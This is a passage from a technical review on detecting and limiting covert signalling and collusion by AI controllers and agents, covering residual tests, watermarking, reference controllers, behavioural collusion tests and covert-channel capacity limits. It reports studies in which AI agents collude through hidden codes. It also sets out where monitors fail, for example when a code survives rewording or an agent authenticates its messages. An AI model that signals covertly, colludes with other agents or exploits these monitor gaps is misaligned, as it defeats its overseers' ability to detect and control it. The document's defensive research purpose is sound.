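None of the benchmarks in these studies contains covert signalling. The attacks on SWaT and WADI were meant to interfere with the process or falsify its readings. In one SWaT attack, the attackers forced a valve open until a tank overflowed. Blakely's small setpoint changes carried no message, and the faults in the distillation plant were accidental or staged. *NoBOOM*, a newer collection of real chemical-plant data, includes records from a running process at BASF, but it is also meant for finding anomalies and has no stated sender or receiver.

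An F1 score of 0.832 therefore doesn't estimate the chance of catching a signalling controller, which could be higher or lower. A signal could be much fainter than any attack in the benchmarks, but it could also last for months and give the watcher far more data than a ten-minute attack. Suppose a faint signal raised the share of readings flagged from 0.1% to 0.2%. The detector's recall would be only 0.2%, but at one reading a second, the plant would have about 173 flags a day instead of 86. A watcher could spot that increase within a day if the false alarms were independent and their normal rate steady, though Shi and colleagues' results suggest that the rate may vary widely.

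A plant owner can measure false alarms without example signals, by running the detector on months of the plant's records and investigating what it flags. Measuring missed signals is much harder, because it requires records known to contain a signal. Until somebody produces such records in a working plant or a realistic testbed, a low false-alarm rate could mean either that a detector is well calibrated or that it responds to very little.

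Detectors like the digital twin of Kreso and colleagues treat the controller's commands as known inputs and test whether the plant responded as it should. This can expose a falsified sensor. But if an AI controller opened a valve slightly to send a message, the twin would include that command in its prediction, the water would rise as predicted and the residual would stay normal. PCA and similar methods can test the commands too, but only by comparing them with past commands, which the same controller may have chosen.

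## Which checks still work when the controller itself is the suspect?

Most industrial detectors, like the digital twin of Kreso and colleagues, take the controller's commands as given, so they would miss a signal sent through valid commands. Existing checks can still expose false sensor readings, commands altered on the way to a valve, and devices that did not move when they should have. The closest published approach to testing the commands themselves reruns the plant's control program and compares the outputs. Its developers tested it on sabotage, not signalling, and it would be much harder to apply to an AI.

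### How the command cancels out

Attack models usually place the attacker between the controller and the plant, which is reasonable for studying an intruder on the network but leaves out a controller that misbehaves. In *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of the field, an attack can alter the commands sent to the plant and the sensor readings sent to the controller, but the controller itself follows fixed equations. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) considers only false sensor data. It treats the link from controller to actuator as secure because the two sit close together.

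The tank model shows what this does to a residual test. As before, the level follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + v(k) and the sensor reports y(k) = x(k) + n(k), with command u, process noise v and sensor error n. The detector runs a model of the tank alongside the real one. It gives the model the same command and corrects the estimated level, x̂, by a fraction L of the latest residual:

x̂(k+1) = x̂(k) + u(k) + L[y(k) − x̂(k)]

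Subtracting this from the equation for the level gives the error in the estimate, e = x − x̂:

e(k+1) = (1 − L)e(k) + v(k) − L·n(k)

The command cancels out, so the residual equals e + n and contains only noise, regardless of why the valve moved. A longer record or a lower threshold would not help.

The cancellation is exact only if the model is exact. If the model overstates the valve's flow by 2%, then 2% of the effect of every command stays in the residual. But innocent commands leave the same kind of trace as signalling ones, so the error does little to help a watcher detect signalling.

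### Small biases in the sensors

Residual tests have improved at the problem they were built for. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) consider an attacker who adds a constant error to some of a plant's sensors. A standard Kalman filter gradually adjusts its estimate to fit the false readings, so the residual may jump at first and then shrink below the alarm threshold.

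For any given correction L, Dong and Teixeira find the bias that is hardest to detect while still doing a set amount of harm. They then look for the L that makes this worst-case bias as detectable as possible, measured by relative entropy.

The tests used a simulated building with six rooms, four of them air-conditioned, and five temperature sensors. In one test, where the bias grew slowly and the false-alarm rate was 0.5%, the Kalman filter took an average of 43.7 readings to raise the alarm and the best new detector took 25. The improvement depends on a good model of the building. The new detector's false-alarm rate rose to 1.3% with a model error of 15% and to 8% with an error of 20%.

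Dong and Teixeira's work is relevant to signalling only if somebody falsifies readings, perhaps to hide what a valve has done. Their detector treats the command as a known input, so the command cancels out, as it does in the tank. Their worst-case attack must also do a minimum amount of harm, which a message need not do.

In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) describe a simulated chemical reactor in which the residual test fails. An attacker slowly biases the level readings, and the reactor overflows 34 hours later without an alarm. They propose warning operators whenever a hidden attack *could* push the plant into an unsafe state, given its present condition and the detector's threshold. Such warnings could prevent an overflow, but they would do nothing about a controller that signalled while the plant stayed far from danger.

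### Fingerprints of valves and pumps

A valve takes time to turn, and the flow then takes time to build up. Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Time Constant*, use the combined delay as a fingerprint. The delay depends on small manufacturing differences between devices and on the pipework around them, and a flow or level sensor can measure it without relying on data from the valve.

In a laboratory water loop, five valves of the same model had mostly distinct timings. On the SWaT testbed, the best classifiers identified two valves and two pumps with 100% accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues then connected a detector to the live plant for ten hours and launched 521 short attacks of seven kinds. The detector caught all 105 attacks that switched a device on and off repeatedly. It caught only 52.6% of the 116 that sent a device a single unauthorised command, partly because some commands matched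 the device's existing state. It caught 17% of the attacks that replaced flow readings with a constant, which made it appear that no device had switched.

A fingerprint can show that the right device moved and that the readings came from it, but not why the controller ordered the movement. A signalling controller's commands would still produce genuine fingerprints. The method also times complete switches between on and off, so it might miss a control valve opening a few per cent further.

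A watcher could still use fingerprints to check the logs, because the way the flow built up may show which of two equally fast pumps ran.

### Secret noise in the commands

In physical watermarking, a trusted party adds a small, secret, random movement to each command. This is mainly meant to catch old readings replayed as new, which no detector in Blakely's comparison caught. The watermark can expose replayed readings because they contain the plant's response to old random movements instead of the current ones.

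*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the test. The watcher's model accounts for the watermark, so the residual is unrelated to the watermark when the readings are genuine. Replayed readings lack the response that the model predicts, so the residual becomes correlated with the watermark.

A stronger watermark is easier to check but disturbs the plant more. Suppose a simple loop has a perfect sensor and a watermark whose standard deviation is a tenth of the process noise's. The watermark raises the variance of the water level by 1%, and the watcher needs about 1,300 readings to detect a replay with 1% false alarms and 10% misses. With three times that standard deviation, the watermark raises the variance by 9%, but the watcher needs only about 160 readings.

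*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that engineers can calculate the performance loss precisely for linear plants. The extra movement can also shorten an actuator's life, according to *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026). Azzam and colleagues think the trade-off may be unacceptable in safety-critical plants.

*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) applies watermarking to a learned controller that works from images. It adds a watermark to the controller's commands and checks later images for the watermark's effect. If the check points strongly to an attack, a simpler controller that does not use the images takes over. However, the check is meant to detect attacks on the image stream, and it assumes that the learned controller can be trusted.

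A watermark is unreliable if the suspect controller generates it. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a watermark made of random delays, which SWaT's controller both generated and checked. A five-second delay was hard to tell from ordinary variation, but delays of more than 35 seconds exposed a replay. A dishonest controller would know the delays, so it could fake the expected response.

A separate device could add the watermark noise after the command had left the controller, which would keep the watermark secret from the controller. The check would show that the readings were fresh, but it would not expose a covert signal, because the plant would respond to both the watermark and the command as the model predicted. A watcher who did not know about the watermark could also mistake it for a covert signal, as could happen with the authentication signals hidden in Modbus messages.

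### Codes that protect a command on its way

Some schemes avoid the loss of performance by scrambling signals and then restoring them. In *Switching Multiplicative Watermark Design Against Covert Attacks*, Gallo, Anand and colleagues (2025) put a pair of filters on each link between controller and plant, one to change the signal and the other to reverse the change exactly. The filters' settings must change over time, because an attacker who learned them could again avoid detection. The scheme trusts the controller, which is on the same side of the link as the anomaly detector.

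In *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Taheri, Khorasani and Meskin (2025) place an encoder beside the controller and a decoder at the plant. The decoder recovers the original command exactly unless an intruder changes the coded command, in which case decoding spreads the change so that it affects sensors the intruder cannot alter. The scheme needs one secure command channel and two secure sensor channels, but it works even if the intruder knows the code.

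Taheri and colleagues tested the code on a simulated fighter aircraft with four control inputs and three sensors. The code revealed an attack by an intruder who had compromised three inputs and one sensor, which otherwise left no visible trace in the readings. The proofs leave out noise, although the simulation includes it.

Both schemes protect whatever the controller sends. If the controller had put a message in its command, the encoder would accept the command like any other and the decoder would deliver it to the valve unchanged.

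### Why the watcher needs its own sensors

*A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) considers an intruder who can alter the commands sent to a linear plant and every reading that comes back, and who has an accurate model of the plant. Smith proved that this intruder can steer the plant while the honest controller receives exactly the readings it would have received without the intrusion. No test of those readings can therefore reveal the intruder, even if the controller knows the noise perfectly or sends probing signals.

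In Smith's simulation of two irrigation canals, the water in one canal was ten centimetres below its reported level for roughly a day. A second level sensor with its own line to a separate recorder would have shown the gap almost at once.

A suspect controller could deceive the operators and auditors. If the plant's database stores only what the controller reports, they are in the same position as Smith's honest controller. A better statistical test cannot solve this problem, because the false record may match a healthy plant in every detail. They need measurements that the controller cannot alter, such as those from a position sensor on the valve stem or a power meter on the pump, stored on a recorder that the controller cannot access.

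Where the sensors go matters as much as how many there are. In Taheri and colleagues' aircraft model, three of the four inputs affect all three sensors, but the fourth affects only one. A watcher would learn nothing about that input by protecting the other two sensors. Azzam and colleagues also point out that adding sensors is often difficult and expensive.

Independent sensors show what the valve did, which is essential if the controller's logs may be false. But a signalling controller might log every movement accurately, and the watcher still wouldn't know whether the movements carried a message.

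### Limits on what the controller may do

A few designs treat the controller as a suspect. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) puts a small checking program in a protected part of the controller's own processor, where the rest of the software cannot alter it. The checker reads the sensors first, keeps its own copy of the settings and calculates the range a healthy system should stay within. If the system leaves that range, a backup controller can take over.

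In a test on a simulated anti-lock braking system, a car slowing from 126 to 18 kilometres per hour normally needed 62.9 metres. A severe change to the controller's setpoint increased this to 90.7 metres. With the checker running, the car needed 63.9 metres, because the checker detected the change in 0.18 seconds and switched controllers.

Longari and colleagues kept the main controller out of the protected area because a larger trusted program is harder to verify, especially if it uses machine learning. The same reasoning applies to a plant controlled by an AI, because the plant's owner would need to trust only the small checker inside the protected area.

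The checker tests whether the system's behaviour is safe. Longari and colleagues accept that it will miss any tampering that stays within the bounds, and say that this "is not an issue" because the brakes still work properly. They are right about sabotage, but a controller could send covert signals without leaving the bounds, which in a real plant would have to be wide enough to allow for process noise.

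### Rerunning the control program

A reference controller offers a more direct test. The watcher gives it the same inputs as the real controller and compares the two controllers' commands. In *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018) built SCADMAN, a system of this kind for plants in which several controllers share the work.

SCADMAN merges the programs of all the plant's controllers into one and runs it on a separate, protected computer. In each cycle, a model of the plant predicts the sensor readings. If the reported readings are close enough to the prediction, the merged program uses them to work out which commands the real controllers could properly have given. SCADMAN raises an alarm if an actual command is not among them.

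When a program switches a valve at a fixed level, a sensor error of a millimetre may make it close the valve slightly early or late. SCADMAN therefore runs the program on the original reading, a slightly higher one and a slightly lower one, and accepts any of the resulting commands.

Adepu and colleagues tested SCADMAN on seven days of records from SWaT, with 36 attacks. It detected every attack. Without the allowance for small errors, its false-alarm rate was 0.36%. With the allowance and a tolerance of five millimetres in the tank levels, it raised no false alarms. An ordinary computer processed the seven days of records in 51 hours, so the method could keep up with a live plant.

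The result is impressive, but several of its conditions would not hold for a signalling AI. Adepu and colleagues excluded attacks that only leak data. They also accept that changes within the error margin go undetected, because the plant's safety limits still apply. SCADMAN also relies on uncompromised controllers elsewhere in the plant, whose readings would contradict a false report. If one compromised controller ran everything, it could report consistent false readings. An AI in charge of a whole cooling system would be close to this case, unless the owner had installed independent sensors.

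*Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also addresses the integrity of control programs, using a neural network's predictions. As of early December 2026, no published test appears to look for covert signalling by comparing a controller's commands with those of a reference.

### How an honest AI would differ from its reference

SCADMAN works well because the programs in SWaT's controllers are fixed and the plant's engineers have the source code, so a mismatch outside the error margin is suspicious. It is unclear how much an industrial AI's commands vary in ordinary use, but several innocent causes could make them differ from a reference:

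- An AI may base its choice on recent history. A reference that started an hour later, or missed one reading, could reach a different decision.
- Some learned controllers choose partly at random, particularly while they are still learning.
- Engineers retrain models as equipment and conditions change. A reference from last month may disagree with today's version for good reasons.
- Different processors can round numbers slightly differently. This rarely matters, but it can tip the balance when two actions score almost the same.

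Such near-ties may be common. Suppose moving a cooling setpoint one degree from its best value uses 1% more energy, and the extra energy use grows with the square of the distance. Moving it a tenth of a degree then uses only 0.01% more. Two honest controllers could choose setpoints that far apart all day, and the energy bill would not show which was right.

Feedback makes the comparison even harder. If the reference ran in its own simulation, one small disagreement would change the simulated temperature, which would change the next decision, and the simulation and the plant could diverge. SCADMAN limits this by starting each cycle from the plant's accepted readings. However, once a slow deviation is accepted, it becomes part of the starting point for the next comparison.

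A more basic difficulty is choosing what to compare the controller with. An exact copy of the AI, given the same inputs, memory and random numbers, should issue almost the same commands, so a mismatch would suggest that somebody had tampered with the software or the commands. But if the model had learned during training to signal, its copy would produce the same signals, and comparing the two would not reveal them.

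A separately built reference might not share that habit, but it would also differ from the AI for innocent reasons. An owner who installs an AI to outperform an older controller expects the two to behave differently. Adepu and colleagues did not face this choice, because people had written SWaT's control programs and knew what each instruction was for.

### The checks compared

Each check depends on the honesty or accuracy of whatever is in the second column.

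| Check | What it trusts | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual test | The recorded commands and the plant model | False readings, or a plant that did not respond as it should | A message in commands that the plant obeyed |
| Actuator fingerprint | Earlier records of each device's timing | Whether the right device completed a switch | Why the controller ordered it, or the purpose of a small adjustment |
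| Added-noise watermark | Whoever adds the noise and keeps it secret | Replayed readings | A message in the command beneath the noise |
| Multiplicative watermark or dynamic coding | The controller and the equipment that encodes its commands; dynamic coding also needs three secure channels | Tampering between the controller and the plant | Anything that the controller itself put in the command |
| Bounds check in protected hardware | The checker, its bounds and the incoming sensor data | Behaviour outside the permitted range | Signalling within that range |
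| Independent sensors | The sensors and a recorder outside the controller's reach | False logs and unreported movements | Whether a truthfully reported movement carried a message |
| Rerun of the control program | The reference program, the plant model and some honest controllers or sensors | Commands that the program would not have given | Changes within the error margin, or signalling that the reference shares |

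## Can hidden signals be found by watching who responds to them?

A hidden message is of little use unless somebody acts on it, so a watcher can test how the receiver responds instead of examining the message. In a simulated market, such a test identified a pair of AI agents with a private code when monitors that read the messages could not. Nobody ran these tests in a plant, where honest controllers constantly react to one another and the watcher may not be able to see the receiver.

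### Why a receiver may give a message away

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that hidden messages are normally a means to an end, so their value must eventually show in what the receiver does. They compare the receiver with a "Sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code:

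gap = (receiver's improvement with the message) − (Sentinel's improvement with the message)

Suppose a message raises the receiver's success rate from 50% to 80%, but the Sentinel's only from 50% to 55%. The gap of 25 percentage points means the message must contain something only the receiver can use.

The watcher doesn't need to know what innocent messages look like, which is an advantage with an AI controller. The comparison can even detect a hidden signal in a message that is statistically identical to an innocent one, which analysing the message alone could not do. In the break-in experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the receiver with no memory of earlier rounds had much the same role as a Sentinel.

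### Players whose actions fit together

Detecting collusion from behaviour is an idea that predates language models. In *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013) looked for collusion in simulated three-player poker. They estimated how much each player's actions helped or hurt every other player, then scored each pair by how much better the two treated each other than the third player.

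In Mazrooei and colleagues' worked example, B gains 8 points and C loses 5 from player A's actions, while A gains 13 and C loses 7 from B's actions. A and B score (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33 as a pair, and the other two pairs score below zero. The researchers meant the scores to help human investigators decide whom to look at first, not to prove collusion.

Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, used mutual information, which measures how much one player's action reveals about another's:

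I = average of log₂[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that actions a and b occur together. In Rock Paper Scissors, two players who choose independently share no information. If each move is equally common and one player's move always determines the other's, they share log₂ 3 bits (about 1.58) per round. Bonjour and colleagues detected varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors and extended the method to poker.

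An observer can measure the mutual information between two parties' actions without knowing the code or even seeing a message. But it rises whenever those actions are related, whatever the reason. For example, the actions of two honest traders who follow the same public price would also have mutual information.

### Rewording the message

In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) tried to separate a private code from these other causes by rewording a message without changing its meaning. A partner who is reading a code in the wording should then act differently, while an uninvolved agent put in the partner's place should not.

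The experiment used a simulated market in which one language model played all three sellers and all three buyers. Each market lasted ten hours, and each seller could send one message an hour to the other sellers. In four of the five conditions, two sellers had a private instruction saying that their bonus depended on their combined profit. In two of those four, the instruction also contained a code for one seller to tell the other to keep or lower its price. The coded messages were short, ordinary remarks about the market, taken from a script.

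The test ran afterwards, on the logs:

1. It took the prompt that the partner had received in a given hour, including the speaker's message.
2. It gave the prompt to fresh copies of the model and collected ten replies to the original message and five to a reworded one.
3. It repeated this with an outsider, another copy of the model in the same seat but without the partner's private instruction, memory or notes.
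4. It sorted each reply by whether the seller lowered, held, raised or withdrew its price, and measured how far the rewording had shifted the replies.

Denamganaï measured the shift as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each action's share. The distance is 0 if the shares stay the same and 1 if, for example, a listener always holds its price after the original message and always lowers it after the reworded one. Even two sets of replies to the same message differ a little by chance, so Denamganaï split the ten replies to the original message in half, measured the distance between the halves and subtracted it. The final gap is the partner's distance minus the outsider's.

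The table shows the average gap over 40 sampled hours, with 95% intervals, and the number of markets that an AI monitor flagged when it read every seller's messages. The fifth condition has two rows because the speaker's plain words sometimes matched the code and sometimes contradicted it.

| Condition | Gap | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
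| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with plain words that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with plain words that contradict it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | same 10 markets |

The separation is clear. With the code, rewording the message changed what the partner did and left the outsider's behaviour almost unchanged.

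Monitors that only read messages did badly. One that saw just the speaker's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Part of that failure was unavoidable, because when the pair shared a bonus, the same script supplied the messages with and without the code. The monitor that read everyone's messages never named the right pair, and it flagged nine of the ten markets in which nobody had been told to collude. The sellers in those markets were openly discussing price floors, which some regulators might call collusion, so the false alarms may be partly due to how the markets were labelled. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that agents can recognise partners from clues in public discussion that are too weak for a monitor to act on with confidence.

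Denamganaï is open about what the test would miss:

- A code carried by *what* the speaker chooses to say survives rewording, so the gap stays at zero.
- The test changes only the latest message, so it would miss a convention that depends on earlier ones.
- The outsider is a copy of the same model. If training had given every copy the convention, the outsider would react too and the gap would shrink.
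- Two parties that expect the test could authenticate their messages and defeat it.
- A pair that colludes through a shared reward alone, without messages, leaves nothing to reword.

The study also used a code that the researcher supplied, in one market setup with one model. The intervals describe averages over ten markets. The study gives no false-alarm rate for judging a single market, which an owner with one plant would need.

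### Blocking the message

Another way to test a receiver is to withhold the message. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studied auction bidders that passed internal numerical states directly to one another, so there was no text to read. It compared a bidder's behaviour when it received the suspect state with its behaviour when the state was blocked or replaced with a neutral one.

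In auctions with 25 to 100 bidders, this comparison ranked coded exchanges above the others every time, while a check for unusual-looking states did little or no better than chance. Each setting had at most 12 groups of test cases, though, and the researchers had told the receiver to expect a private message and work out its intent. The method also needs a matching decision made without the message. In software, the same auction can easily be run twice to get one, but conditions in a physical plant never repeat exactly.

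### Larger groups of agents

With many agents, a watcher must also work out which ones to compare. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for agents from different organisations, where nobody can inspect all the models. It combines mutual information across repeated runs with the timing of actions, the pattern of tool calls and changes in language. It also shuffles the agents' identities, on the assumption that honest agents are interchangeable and shuffling them should make no difference.

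The paper, submitted in August 2026, has no experimental results yet, and Ghanem labels the numbers in its results tables as illustrative placeholders. Its theory gives the same kind of limit that relative entropy gives for a plant's readings. Under this theory, a monitor that sees only some of the messages has less evidence. Ghanem also warns that a detector that restarts each session can miss a message spread over several sessions, and suggests linking each agent's records over time.

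In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler approach, which measures collusion by how far a group's result falls short of what it achieves in normal operation. The agents in each group shared a task, talked to each other and acted through tool calls. When two agents had a secret channel, most of the nineteen models tested colluded to some extent without being asked to. But agents often planned in conversation to collude and then acted innocently, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In those cases, someone reading only the messages would overestimate the collusion. In a plant, the *Colosseum* measure would miss signalling that did not make the results worse.

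Looking inside the models might catch a receiver before it acts. Some published detectors seem almost perfect, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that they mostly detect the instruction to collude. In their tests, one published method could not tell colluders from agents that had received the instruction and refused. Their own best detector separated the two groups perfectly, scoring 1.00 where chance is 0.5, but its score fell to 0.61 once the instruction was removed from the text the model saw.

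Their detectors scored 0.995 on agents whose collusive goal had been trained into the model. This result is more hopeful for detecting collusion by AI controllers, which may have no written instruction to find. However, the agents were language models, and the detectors may have picked up some other trace of the training.

Mohsin and Rahman also found that a simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' preferred option scored 0.990 after the vote but found nothing before it. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues more generally that watching for effects helps only if they appear in time to prevent harm.

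### Controllers that react for innocent reasons

None of these studies tested a plant, so how far their methods would carry over is a matter of reasoning.

The first obstacle is the physical connection between controllers, which makes a downstream controller respond to an upstream valve whether or not there is a message. Suppose two controllers' adjustments have a correlation of 0.8 for this reason alone. If both vary in a bell curve, each pair of adjustments shares

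½ log₂[1/(1 − 0.8²)] ≈ 0.74 bits

The earlier limit of 60 bits a day for a well-hidden message is about 0.0007 bits per use. The ordinary statistical dependence between controllers that aren't signalling is roughly a thousand times larger. Two controllers with no pipe between them can also be correlated, because both respond to the same hot afternoon.

Subtracting the effect of the physical connection does not reveal a hidden message, because a message sent through the water arrives in the same readings the downstream controller uses to make its ordinary decisions. Once the watcher has accounted for all of those readings, no unexplained response remains, whether or not there was a message. The watcher can learn more by checking which details of the readings the controller responds to, and whether an honest controller would have any reason to respond to them.

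Plants do keep logs, so a watcher could try something like Denamganaï's test. It would replay the downstream controller's readings with the small irregularities from the upstream valve changed, and see whether the controller's commands changed more than an outsider's. Several things would make this harder than with text:

- Rewording keeps a message's meaning, but a small change in flow is a real physical event that a good controller may need to correct. In Witsenhausen's problem, the movement that signals is also the movement that controls the plant, so the two cannot be separated.
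- A faint signal may extend over thousands of readings, and a receiver that averages them would barely react to a change in the last one. Changing hours of readings means simulating how the plant would have responded, and the simulation's errors could be larger than the signal.
- An outsider would be as hard to find as a reference controller. A copy would share the suspect's habits, and a different controller might simply be tuned differently: one with twice the gain reacts twice as strongly to *any* change, which would produce a gap with no code at all.

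Shuffling identities would not work either, because a boiler's controller is not interchangeable with a water tank's. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) looks for internal concepts that two agents share with no others. Its method has the same limitation, because it requires every agent to be a copy of one model and assumes that the honest agents share a role.

An owner could also block any message by handing the upstream valve to a simple controller on randomly chosen days. Over enough days, differences in weather and demand between those days and the rest would tend to even out. If the downstream AI behaved differently on those days in ways that the plant model could not explain, the owner would have reason to look more closely. This would not prove signalling, because the downstream AI might just have learned how the upstream AI usually behaves.

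Testing more pairs of controllers produces more false alarms. Thirty controllers form 870 possible sender-receiver pairs, so a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about nine of them. The test would be most informative for controllers that the owner has deliberately separated and that should have no effect on each other, because a response would have fewer innocent explanations.

### Receivers that show no response

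All of these tests need a receiver whose behaviour the watcher can see. A microphone in the car park records the signal without responding to it, and whoever reads the recording may act somewhere else. A program inside the plant that only stores what it learns gives the watcher nothing to measure until it uses the information.

Even a controller that responds may do so only once. Schroeder de Witt argues that a single bit can do serious damage if sender and receiver already share an understanding of what matters. A message telling another controller when to act might produce no visible response for months, and during that time a test that averages behaviour over many ordinary hours would find no difference.

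## What limits a hidden channel that nobody has detected?

A plant's owner can limit a hidden message without detecting it, by restricting what the controller can vary and what other parties can observe. Computer security analysts have taken this approach since the 1980s. They estimate the most that a covert channel could carry, then try to reduce that to a tolerable level. The approach doesn't require the receiver to respond visibly. However, the published measurements of its benefits and drawbacks come from computers, and estimates of its effect on valves and pumps rest mostly on calculation.

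### From the Orange Book to the current US control

The US Defense Department first published its criteria for evaluating secure computers, known as the Orange Book, in 1983. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, set out how much leakage was too much:

- More than 100 bits per second was "high", because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate.
- Less than 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings, since reducing such slow channels could be very expensive.
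- Above 0.1 bits per second, a system should where possible be able to record the channel's use for auditors.

Developers of the more secure classes of system had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each. Gligor's 1993 guide recommends eliminating a channel where practical, for example by giving each party its own share of memory. Otherwise, designers can slow the channel with noise or delays, or audit it to deter people from using it.

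Gligor points out that an auditor often can't tell covert use of a function from innocent use, or a real message from noise. Both problems also arise with valves, and reducing the channel's capacity avoids them.

Gligor also acknowledged that the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second were "not justified based on any specific policy", and gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on the data at risk. In the first, a computer holds 10,000 satellite images of about two million bits each. Even a channel of 10,000 bits per second would need more than an hour to leak 0.2% of them, so Gligor considered the threat negligible. In the second, a computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

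The modern successor is SC-31, a control in NIST's catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53. Its current wording, given in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, requires an organisation to identify "aspects of communications within the system that are potential avenues for covert" storage or timing channels, and then "estimate the maximum bandwidth of those channels". Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* describes two of the three optional additions, which are to test which channels are exploitable and to reduce their bandwidth to values the organisation chooses. The third, in SPARTA's *SC-31(3)*, is to measure the bandwidth of selected channels in the system's real operating environment.

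The fixed thresholds have therefore gone, which meets Gligor's objection but leaves each owner to work out a limit. Few plants are likely to do so, because SC-31 is in none of NIST's baselines, the starting sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. According to CSF Tools, that includes the three baselines for operational technology. The wording of SC-31 also fits a plant poorly. A water level that one controller changes and another reads resembles a storage channel, but a microphone in the car park is hard to count as part of "communications within the system".

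### Estimating a controller's capacity

Gligor's guide recommends a method of estimating capacity that carries over to plants quite easily. It counts N(t), the number of different sequences of actions that a sender could fit into a time t. For long times, the capacity in bits per second is

C = log₂N(t) / t

The estimate deliberately assumes no noise and perfect synchronisation between sender and receiver, so it is an upper limit. On one secure version of Unix, the method gave 47.6 bits per second for one channel and 0.51 for another.

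For a controller that chooses one of M actions every T seconds, N(t) is M multiplied by itself t/T times, and the formula becomes

C = log₂M / T

Google said in 2018 that its cooling system chose among billions of actions every five minutes. A billion options amount to about 30 bits, so a channel hidden in those choices could carry at most about 30/300 = 0.1 bits per second, or 8,600 bits a day. The Orange Book also recommended auditing covert channels faster than 0.1 bits per second. The true capacity would be much lower, because most of those actions would have been bad for the data centre and no receiver could have told all of them apart.

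An owner can calculate this ceiling from the controller's specification, without knowing the code or what an honest controller would have done. The detectors and reference controllers in earlier sections require at least some of that knowledge. The estimate must include every choice left to the controller. If the controller can also decide when to act, the timing of its commands increases the number of possible sequences.

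A tighter estimate takes noise into account. If the controller's free movements and the noise both follow a bell curve, each command can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

Here S is the variance of those movements at the receiver, and N is the variance of the noise left in the receiver's readings after any averaging. Suppose the controller can move a water level with a standard deviation of five millimetres, and the noise has a standard deviation of one millimetre. Each command then carries at most 2.35 bits, or 677 bits a day at one command every five minutes. If the owner narrows the controller's range to a standard deviation of one millimetre, the limit falls to 144 bits a day, but performance also falls, as with Google's narrow operating range.

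### What the measures would cost in a plant

A hidden channel needs a sender that is free to vary something, a receiver that can observe the variation, and a convention they share. None of the studies described so far measured how much the countermeasures below would reduce a hidden channel's capacity in a plant, and the figures for the tank are calculations.

**Coarser command steps** leave the controller fewer values to signal with. A valve that moves in steps of 0.1% has 1,001 positions, or about 10 bits per command. With steps of 5% it has 21 positions, or 4.4 bits. Making the steps fifty times as coarse removes only a little over half of the capacity, and it also makes control less accurate. Suppose the valve passes two litres per second when fully open and feeds a tank with a floor of two square metres. The flow at the nearest available position may be off by 0.05 litres per second,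 which makes the level drift by 1.5 millimetres a minute. To correct this, the valve would have to keep switching between neighbouring positions, and would wear faster.

**Fewer commands** also reduce freedom, and more efficiently, because a tenth as many commands can carry only a tenth as much hidden information. But the plant then responds more slowly. If an extra litre per second starts flowing into the tank, the level can rise three centimetres before the next command when commands come once a minute, and 30 centimetres when they come every ten minutes.

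**Slower valve movement** is a worse trade-off in this example. If the valve can travel only 1% per second and receives a command every ten seconds, it can reach about 200 positions by the next command instead of 1,001, which reduces the capacity by less than a quarter. Closing the valve fully would take 100 seconds, during which another 100 litres would enter the tank and raise the level by five centimetres.

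Delays are easier to place in computers than in plants. Gligor's guide puts them where a program receives an error message, because errors are rare in normal use and the delay has almost no effect on performance. In a plant, the rare events include emergencies, when a delay is most dangerous, so any limit on commands would have to exempt emergency shutdowns. Gligor also advises making delays adjustable so that administrators can see how each one affects performance, which seems sensible for plants too.

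The owner can avoid many of these drawbacks by letting the AI choose setpoints on a slow, fixed schedule while a PID controller makes the fast corrections. The AI then has few chances to vary its output, and the PID controller follows a fixed formula. Meta's cooling system already divides control in a similar way, though for ordinary engineering reasons. The owner gives up any improvement the AI could have made by controlling the valve directly.

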